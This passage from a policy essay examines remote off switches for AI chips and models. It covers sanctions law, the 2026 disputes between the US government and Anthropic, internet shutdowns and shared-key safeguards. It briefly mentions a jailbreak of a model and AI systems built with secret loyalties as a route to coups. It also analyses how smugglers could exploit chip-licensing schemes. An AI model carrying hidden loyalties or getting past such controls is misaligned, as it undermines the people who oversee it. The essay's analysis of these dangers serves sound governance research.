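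The EU's Blocking Statute, a 1996 law, is a stronger tool. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions named in its annex and lets them sue for resulting losses. *Defending Justice* (2025), by Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group that the United States later put on the same sanctions list, explains that the law was a response to American measures against Cuba, Iran and Libya. The sanctions on the ICC are not in the annex. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) calls for the Commission to add them before the April licence expires. In November, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called this a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). News' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026) reported that on 4 December the EU's justice commissioner still declined to say whether the sanctions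 would be added, though the Commission had by then published a notice encouraging European suppliers to keep serving the court.

An earlier case suggests that the statute would give users limited protection. In 2018, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran's Hamburg branch. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may normally end such a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason, and judges must weigh the losses it would suffer by keeping the customer. The ruling helps a user who can afford a lawsuit, but it does not remove the supplier's fear of losing the American market or give an American parent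 company a defence in the United States.

### Moving to other software and European clouds

The ICC has done more to reduce its own reliance on the United States. *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* cites a report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the court planned to switch to openDesk, a German office package. By 25 September 2026, two weeks before the United States listed the court, it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, says it has also reorganised its finances to avoid the dollar and American banks, according to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*.

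ProcoliX's withdrawal that same month shows that replacing an American supplier with a European one is not enough. It matters more that openDesk is open-source, so anyone with a copy may run and change it. If every supplier stopped serving the court, its staff could keep the programs running on their own computers. Finding people to maintain the programs and somewhere to put the servers would be a lot of work, but no outsider could close the staff's accounts.

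European governments depend on American companies on a much larger scale. Cybernews puts the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Europe's cloud market at about 70%. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, the first level requires companies to store and process data in the EU. The third requires European ownership and control, although the Commission could recognise some foreign providers. The fourth allows no interference from outside the EU. The Commission thinks only about 1% of public services need the fourth level.

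On 11 November, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill presented a draft report that would keep the four levels but add common standards and accredited auditors. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The bill also aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Parliament has not settled its position. The EU does not expect to adopt the law before late 2027, which is too late for the court's April deadline.

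A European-owned cloud would make it much harder for Washington to have a hospital's or ministry's account closed, but its owner might still give in to the same fear that ProcoliX did. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the law could push public bodies towards certified providers that cannot handle serious AI workloads, and notes that the proposal does not specify whether the computers used for training will face different requirements. A European-owned data centre will most likely still be full of Nvidia chips running firmware that Nvidia signs. It is hard to see how that would meet the fourth level, which requires full transparency and control over the software supply chain.

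### Rented and owned AI chips

If the United States sanctions a company that rents AI chips from an American cloud provider, the company can lose access to them as Khan lost his email. Like Nayara, it may be unable to retrieve its data, which for an AI developer would include a half-trained model. An eleven-week training run could finish if the government allowed 180 days to wind down. Without a wind-down period, the run would stop at once, and the developer could resume elsewhere only if it had kept a recent copy of the model outside the provider's data centres.

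A licence like the one for the court's software would be only a partial remedy, because it excludes goods and software controlled under US export laws. Those controls cover advanced AI chips, so a sanctioned customer might keep its email and storage but get no new chips. The United States has also used the controls against an American developer, Anthropic.

Suppose instead that the company owns 10,000 Nvidia chips in its own building outside the United States. Nvidia would face the same legal duty and penalties, and would be just as cautious. It would stop selling to the company and end its support and firmware updates. But the chips would keep working, because they need nothing further from Nvidia. The company would be worse off if it kept its chips in a data centre run by an American firm. The sanctions order freezes a listed person's property in the possession of any American company,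 so the firm could not hand the chips back without a licence from OFAC.

Operating licences would let sanctions stop chips in the owner's own building. The sanctions order forbids suppliers to provide services and does not require them to destroy or disable what they have already sold. Even if Nvidia could send a stop command, the order would not clearly oblige it to. But if the chips needed a new licence every week, renewing it would be a service to a sanctioned customer, which the order forbids. The chips would stop within days under existing sanctions law, without anyone in government deciding that they should.

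## The US government and Anthropic in 2026: withdrawal of models and the Pentagon dispute

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic, an American AI developer, had two disputes over the power to cut off AI models, neither of which involved a switch in a chip. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two sides were already in court because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, partly after an official warned that the company might disable its models during a military operation.

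### The order of 12 June

In the second week of June, Anthropic widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which it had offered only to selected users because of fears about hacking (Newsday, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening.

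The government did not publish the letter or describe a specific threat. The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, in this case to make it perform hacking tasks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

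More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter. But Amazon had little reason to exaggerate the danger, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Outsiders can't settle the question without the test results.

### A new use of export law

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

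Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought Commerce lacked this power.

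According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the government would probably reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer, because foreign laboratories can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. But under the export rules, "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. The rule about military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's lawyers call that scope unprecedented, though they accept that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis.

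Keeping hacking tools from hostile intelligence services is a normal purpose of export control. The order's process was harder to defend, because Anthropic got no published standard and no independent hearing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global.

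There is some evidence of a worse motive. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its Pentagon case, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. He also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that the order showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But the order came from a different department, which had a testing agreement with Anthropic and lifted the controls within three weeks.

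### Customers and the terms of restoration

Customers had had Fable 5 for only a few days, so few can have built much around it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Legion, a legal-technology start-up with employees in Canada, still sued in Washington on 23 June over losing access, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling has been reported, so the argument remains untested.

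Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, letting "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nineteen days. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

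The agreement went further than the jailbreak required, giving the government some influence over future models in return for restoring an existing one. That may be sensible policy, but the two sides negotiated it in private, and the Atlantic Council objects that other companies still have no guidance on what would get their models suspended.

At a G7 summit lunch in June with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports the remark and adds that the order never appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

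### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI announced it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do and told it who the partners were. It also said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

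The restricted stage lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) that the White House then said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The government treated OpenAI much more mildly. OpenAI received a request, had time to plan, and delayed a product that nobody was using yet, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product from its customers within hours. The government could say that OpenAI had cooperated and Anthropic had not, but OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. If that influenced its decision, a single shutdown had given the government leverage over the rest of the industry. Axios similarly wrote in July that AI companies, with the Fable episode fresh in their minds, needed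 to keep the government happy.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He points out that the government had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme voluntary in name only.

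De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She objects to the secrecy, because export rules have long specified which encryption strengths or processor speeds they cover, even when the government kept its own testing methods classified. Without a published threshold, a developer cannot show that officials treated it more harshly than a rival.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

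The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts it in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

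Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Many people who have no quarrel with Anthropic would agree with that principle.

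On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for that ban. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes.

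### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the memorandum justifying the designation. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations.

Michael's best evidence was a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander waiting for an answer would be in much the same position as the Ukrainians who asked Musk to extend Starlink's coverage near Crimea. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

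The technical evidence did not support the fear of a shutdown. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see what the military asks Claude, alter the installed copy or turn it off. To change anything, it has to train a replacement model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this account. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions.

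That smaller risk is real, because a developer could train the next version of a model to refuse certain military tasks. Testing might miss the change, since nobody can inspect a model's weights and list everything it will refuse. Owners of AI chips face a similar risk from their supplier's firmware updates. But the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

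### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute concerned the risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms was neither sabotage nor subversion. She added that the Pentagon had always been free to choose another supplier. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, without a fair process. Michael's memorandum had complained of the company's hostility "through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal designation, Michael had told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

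Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Joel Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief on the government's side in the other case.

The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, where two of three judges upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case also covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training as manipulation, because Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic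 a supply chain risk* reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and due process.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could control Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions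 does not pose the kind of danger that lets the government blacklist it.

The majority's reading could apply to almost any AI developer, since developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument when it asked for a rehearing on 13 October, saying the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured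 the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December there was no report of a decision.

Both rulings stand for now. Contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but they may use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies may use it too. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the appeals court's April decision, which described the risk as "relatively contained".

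The Pentagon feared losing Claude during a war, and Anthropic had reason to fear losing its customers on an official's order. When the Pentagon decided to drop Claude, the government gave itself six months to find a replacement, and Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. In June, by contrast, the government reportedly gave Anthropic ninety minutes.

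### What a switch in the chips would add

The two disputes had different technical outcomes because the models were in different places. Customers used Fable 5 over the internet, so Anthropic could withdraw it in an evening. The company could not withdraw the Pentagon's copy of Claude, which was on computers that Anthropic did not control. If the chips in those computers had had a remote off switch, whoever controlled the switch could have stopped the model by stopping the computers.

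Remote control of the chips would save little time against a company that obeys. A stop command would take seconds and the letter took hours, but an operating licence renewed weekly might have taken days to expire. Speed would matter more against a company that refused or went to court. The government needed Anthropic's staff to turn Fable 5 off, and the company could have asked a judge to intervene before they did, at the risk of penalties. If the government had controlled the chips directly, it would not have needed the company to act.

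A hardware switch would reach much further than the June letter, which covered two models from one company. The government cannot use such a letter to recall a model that people have already downloaded. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which had beaten both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. A switch in Nvidia's chips, which provide most of the AI computing power now being shipped, could stop any model running on them, including a downloaded one.

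Disabling chips remotely would also affect which companies can develop new models. The June order did not stop Anthropic's chips, so the company could go on training its next model, although its foreign employees temporarily lost access to the two newest ones. If a government had disabled the chips, Anthropic would have had to stop its research as well as its sales. Disabling them would also have been much less precise than the order, unless the chips' licences named particular models, as Petrie suggests they might one day.

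The public learned of the unpublished June letter because Anthropic announced it. A complete stop of thousands of chips would be just as hard to hide. But if officials could slow chips slightly through firmware or by issuing licences late, the owner might not discover the order, and so could not announce it or challenge it in court.

### How often governments cut off their own citizens

Internet shutdowns give some idea of how governments use a power to disconnect people in their own countries. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including 85 in Myanmar and 84 in India, together 57% of the total. Governments usually order telephone and internet companies to cut service, and the companies rarely refuse because they need the state's permission to operate. Common occasions are armed conflicts, protests, elections and school examinations,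 where officials want to stop cheating.

The count includes blocks on a single app and cuts in a single district, so it measures frequency better than harm. It also doesn't show how many shutdowns had a good reason. Still, it is evidence that governments would not save a remote off switch for extreme emergencies, since some of them disconnect whole regions for an exam.

Most of these governments could not disable AI chips remotely, because foreign companies design the chips and control the signing keys. A government with that ability might find it politically easier to use than an internet shutdown. Cutting off the internet angers everyone in the area, but disabling one laboratory's chips would directly affect a few hundred researchers and perhaps some customers who could switch to a competitor. The economic cost would deter a government more than public anger, especially if the laboratory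 also supplied the government.

### AI and seizures of power

The most serious political danger is that someone could use control over AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen. Anyone who has wanted to seize power has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, who could refuse. If AI systems become able to do their work, a small group may no longer need them.

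Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could help a coup. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law. Someone who builds AI systems could give them secret loyalties that others fail to detect. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A remote off switch is most relevant to exclusive access. A group normally gains exclusive access by building better AI than its rivals, but if it controlled their chips, it could instead disable those chips while its own kept running. If AI was improving quickly, the shutdown could be short, since a few months' lead might be enough.

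There are good objections to this scenario. The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and disabling a rival's data centre would not by itself give anyone control of a country. If thousands of chips suddenly failed, the rest of the government would also know something was wrong. And the same switch could stop a coup if a court or legislature could use it against the plotters' AI systems.

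Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's point about cooperation also applies to the switch. Lutnick had to sign the order of 12 June and Anthropic's engineers had to carry it out, and the company announced it publicly the same day. With a stop command, only the people who control the signing key would have to agree.

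## Safeguards against whoever holds the switch: from smart meters to shared keys

Electricity suppliers had to decide who should control a remote off switch long before chip designers did. In 2010, Britain planned to replace its 47 million meters with smart meters that could cut off a home remotely. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, computer scientists at Cambridge, examined the plan that year in *Who controls the off switch?* They worried mainly about hackers, but most of their remedies would also restrain a lawful holder who misused the switch.

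### Why suppliers wanted an off switch in every home

Suppliers wanted the switch mainly to deal with unpaid bills. In Europe they could not simply disconnect customers who fell behind, but they could move them to a prepayment tariff. That could take a court order and a home visit, and staff sometimes faced threats. With a smart meter, the supplier could make the change from its office. The paper's announcement on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper describes the aim as avoiding "the hassle of getting court orders". Those orders also protected customers, because a judge saw the case before the supplier could act.

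The government could also use the switch to share out power cuts house by house if electricity ran short. Anderson and Fuloria noted that the government could cut off power to families who missed an energy-saving target, although they saw no immediate threat of this. That would be an abuse in the sense used for AI chips, since nobody had asked for the switch in order to punish people.

Putting so many switches under one control system created a strategic weakness. An enemy who wanted to black out a country had previously needed to damage power stations or substations, which were increasingly well defended. With smart meters, a single set of commands could cut off tens of millions of homes. If the attacker also changed the meters' cryptographic keys, the suppliers could not turn the meters back on. Electricians would have to bypass them by hand, and replacing them all would take years.

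Anderson and Fuloria discussed several remedies:

- Shared control: each meter would recognise the keys of several suppliers, so customers of a hacked company could register with another. To stop a second stolen key from spreading the attack, a takeover might need two companies, or one company and the regulator.
- Backup keys: a spare key, kept offline in a bank vault, could override a stolen one. The regulator would have to ask a court for it.
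- Rate limits: the regulator's equipment might allow only a few thousand meters a day to change hands.
- Local override: a customer could press a button for an extra 20 kilowatt-hours or so, as many prepayment meters already allowed.

They also wanted the meter to give customers about fourteen days' notice before a move to prepayment. But they saw that a supplier or a hacker could get round this rule by sending a command to raise the tariff enormously, which would use up a customer's credit and have the same effect as switching the meter off. An AI chip's owner would face a similar problem if the licensing authority never refused a licence but attached conditions that no company could meet.

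### What Britain adopted

GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, helped redesign the system's security. The agency added protections after finding that the meters' communications relied on a single encryption code, according to IBTimes UK's *GCHQ steps in to combat hackers attempting to crash UK power grid*. By then, suppliers had installed about two million meters. The new design aims to ensure that no single compromise would have a significant impact, according to a blog at Newcastle University. Suppliers must also pass a security assessment before using the network and another every year, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Your Security and Privacy Obligations*.

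The measure closest to the 2010 proposals is a rate limit. Suppliers' commands go through the Data Communications Company (DCC), which runs the national smart-meter network. Each supplier sets a maximum number of commands of a given type for a given period. If it exceeds that number, the DCC holds the commands centrally and they never reach the meters, as Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) explains. Under the Smart Energy Code's definition of *Threshold Anomaly Detection*, the DCC also counts commands from all suppliers together, which should catch an attack spread over several companies.

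This protection had a gap. Suppliers had to set a limit for every critical command, but a supplier that forgot to could send as many as it liked. DCC's *ECoS ADT User Guidelines* (2023) announced that the default limit would change to zero, so that even one such command would be held back. For older meters, DCC's *SMETS1 Supporting Requirements* count an instruction as critical if it could affect the energy supply or a device's security, but not if it is expected to add to the customer's credit. The rules are therefore stricter about cutting people off than about restoring them. That would be a good principle for chips too.

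Britain's limits protect the country much better than they protect a single household, because a supplier that wrongly cut off one family would stay far below any threshold designed to catch a mass attack.

### The same remedies on an AI chip

Each of these remedies could protect the owner of an AI chip that needs an operating licence, but each would also help some smugglers.

If several authorities shared control, an owner whose usual authority refused a licence could apply to another. A smuggler would apply to the most lenient one, so the authorities would need a rule about how many of them had to agree to a licence.

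A court could hold a backup key and use it to license chips that the authority had wrongly refused. In the meter proposal, only the regulator could apply for the key. That would not help if the regulator were the abuser, so chip owners would need the right to apply as well. But thieves would then have a second key to steal, and anyone who stole it could license smuggled chips indefinitely.

A rate limit could stop the holder from disabling more than, say, 1% of an owner's chips a day. An honest company with 10,000 chips would lose 100 on the first day and have time to find a lawyer. But a smuggler's chips would be disabled just as slowly, and before the last one stopped, the smuggler would get the equivalent of about 50 days' work from the full cluster, nearly two-thirds of what an eleven-week training run needs.

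A more basic difficulty is that an authority can switch chips off by letting their licences lapse, which involves no commands that could be counted and held back as the DCC does. The chip could be built to keep running until it received a signed refusal, but that refusal would be a stop command, which a smuggler can block.

Local override seems the best compromise. A chip could have a reserve of fourteen days' use. The owner could draw on it once after a licence ran out, and only a new licence would refill it. A smuggler would get the same fourteen days, or 18% of the eleven-week run, and then have a useless chip. The reserve would be too large only if fourteen days of computing could do serious harm.

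Anderson and Fuloria also suggested raising prices instead of using the switch where that would be enough. When power ran short, a supplier could raise the rate from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours for a customer who had agreed to this, and let the customer decide what to turn off. The equivalent for AI chips would be a fine. Fines would work against a company with a bank account and a reputation, the kind most exposed to abuse of the switch, but hardly at all against a smuggler abroad.

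### Threshold approval

Threshold approval means that an action needs digital signatures from at least *k* of *n* parties. Each party has its own private key. The chip stores the *n* matching public keys and acts only if at least *k* of the signatures it receives are valid. Alternatively, each party can hold a share of a single key, so that producing a signature takes at least *k* of them.

If a stop command needs *k* signatures, a higher *k* protects the owner because more parties must agree to stop the chip. If renewing a licence needs *k* signatures, a higher *k* makes the chip easier to stop because fewer refusals are enough. The chip stops when at least *n* − *k* + 1 of the *n* parties refuse to sign.

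Suppose seven parties can sign a chip's licence. If the licence needs five signatures, three refusals stop the chip, but if it needs only two, six parties must refuse.

Suppose also that each party has a 0.1 probability of refusing a licence improperly, independently of the others. The probability that at least *m* of the seven refuse is the sum of C(7, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(7−*j*) over *j* from *m* to 7, where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* parties from seven. For at least six refusals, this is 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷, or about 0.000006. When a chip ought to stop, suppose that each party refuses with probability 0.8, since some will miss the evidence or hesitate. The same formula, with 0.8 in place of 0.1 and 0.2 in place of 0.9, gives the chance that the chip stops.

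| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chip | Probability of wrongful stoppage | Probability that a justified stoppage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.99999 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0027 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.00018 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.000006 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.0000001 | 0.21 |

A single authority with the same habits would wrongly stop the chip with probability 0.1 and rightly stop it with probability 0.8. Requiring five signatures out of seven for a licence improves both figures. Requiring only two makes abuse extremely unlikely, but a smuggler's chips keep running 42% of the time. The table also applies to stop commands, because a command that needs five signatures has the same odds as a licence that five refusals can stop.

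These figures are for one renewal, but a chip with weekly licences needs eleven renewals in an eleven-week run. If the parties decided afresh each week, the chance of at least one wrongful stoppage would be about 25% with five signatures, 3% with four and 0.007% with two. Frequent renewal therefore weakens the owner's protection even if the voting rule stays the same. In practice, a party that behaves well one week will probably do so the next, so the 25% is too high. The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 are also invented. The right *k* depends on whether a wrongful stoppage or a missed smuggler would do more harm.

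### Signatories who vote together

The low probabilities of abuse depend on the parties acting independently. Suppose three of the seven are close allies that always vote the same way and have a 0.1 probability of abusing their votes together. If three refusals are enough, the allies can stop the chip by themselves, and the probability of wrongful stoppage rises from 0.026 to about 0.10, which is no better than with a single authority. If six refusals are needed, the probability is still only 0.0004, but nearly sixty times as high as with independent parties.

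Pressure from outside can be worse than an alliance. If there is a 1% chance that a powerful government will pressure all seven parties and all will give in, the chance of wrongful stoppage is at least 1% whatever *k* is. The government need not threaten anyone openly. A signatory that depended on American banks might give in before any sanctions applied, as ProcoliX did when it dropped the International Criminal Court as a customer.

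Commercial rivals can share an interest without any agreement. Anderson and Fuloria considered letting any three energy companies admit a newcomer to the market by signing its key, but expected the companies to delay because none would gain from more competition. Seven established AI companies voting on a start-up's licence would have the same reason to delay.

A scheme's designers need to consider who pays the signatories, whose courts can give them orders and whom they compete with, as well as how many there are. Seven agencies of one government may all sign because of a single decision. Three signatures from a court, a foreign regulator and an auditor paid from a fixed fund might protect better against abuse.

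### Nuclear locks and the power of a veto

The usual precedent for multiparty control is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until authorised people unlock it. Sastry and colleagues cite these locks in support of a speculative proposal that AI chips would start a very large training run only after several parties had signed to authorise it. These might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

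The comparison with nuclear weapons works well for stop commands but poorly for licences. A weapon stays unused if one officer refuses to help unlock it, which is almost always the safe result, but a working data centre may stop if one signatory refuses to renew its licence. Anderson and Fuloria saw the same difference with electricity meters, where the problem was turning them back on after an attacker had switched them off. Nuclear planners faced a similar risk that an enemy could make the arsenal useless by killing the only person able to release it, so they arranged for authority to pass quickly to the president's successors and, for some weapons, to combinations of junior officers. A licensing scheme would also need substitutes for signatories who were absent, bankrupt or under attack.

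Requiring several approvals makes it harder for a reckless developer to act alone, but it can also give great power to every party with a veto. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, and add that well-meant vetoes have blocked progress towards the goals they were supposed to serve. Signatories also need details of a training run to judge it, and competitors would want those details too. Cryptographic proofs might one day show that a run met certain conditions without revealing anything else.

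A veto is most dangerous when chips stop working unless every approver signs the next update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign and so disable everyone else's. They therefore separate the decision to make new rules from the decision to extend old ones. A new rule would need every approver's signature, while a majority, or even one approver, could extend the rules already in force. An approver could then block a new restriction but could not shut down the industry by itself.

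This is probably the most useful idea in the literature on shared control, though it has drawbacks. If one signature can extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the looser one for its own data centres. If extension needs a majority and there are only three approvers, any two can threaten to withhold approval to force concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest making the signing device number everything it signs, so that it could not approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

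### FlexHEG and published rules

These voting rules belong to FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design that would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" would check what passed between the chip and the outside world and block anything the rules did not allow. It would stop the chip unless it received new signed firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the chip's secret keys and might destroy the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) specifies that nobody should be able to trigger that mechanism remotely.

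In a talk, *flexHEG* (2025), David Dalrymple, who originated the concept, set out what a device's owner should be able to expect. The device must never help an authority covertly read or alter the owner's data, whatever later updates contain. The authority may prevent some computations, but only under rules it has disclosed, and it must have no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's work. An update could also permanently rule out certain restrictions, so that a government could bind itself never to impose them.

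Open designs would make it possible to check that the ban on secret levers was being followed. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting owners compile the firmware from public source code. Any instruction to slow certain chips would then have to be in code that anyone could read, so owners could find it much more easily than the researchers who spent months extracting the locks from Newag's trains. Owners would still have to trust the hardware. To check it, Aarne and Petrie propose comparing detailed images of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, with the design. If a factory slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

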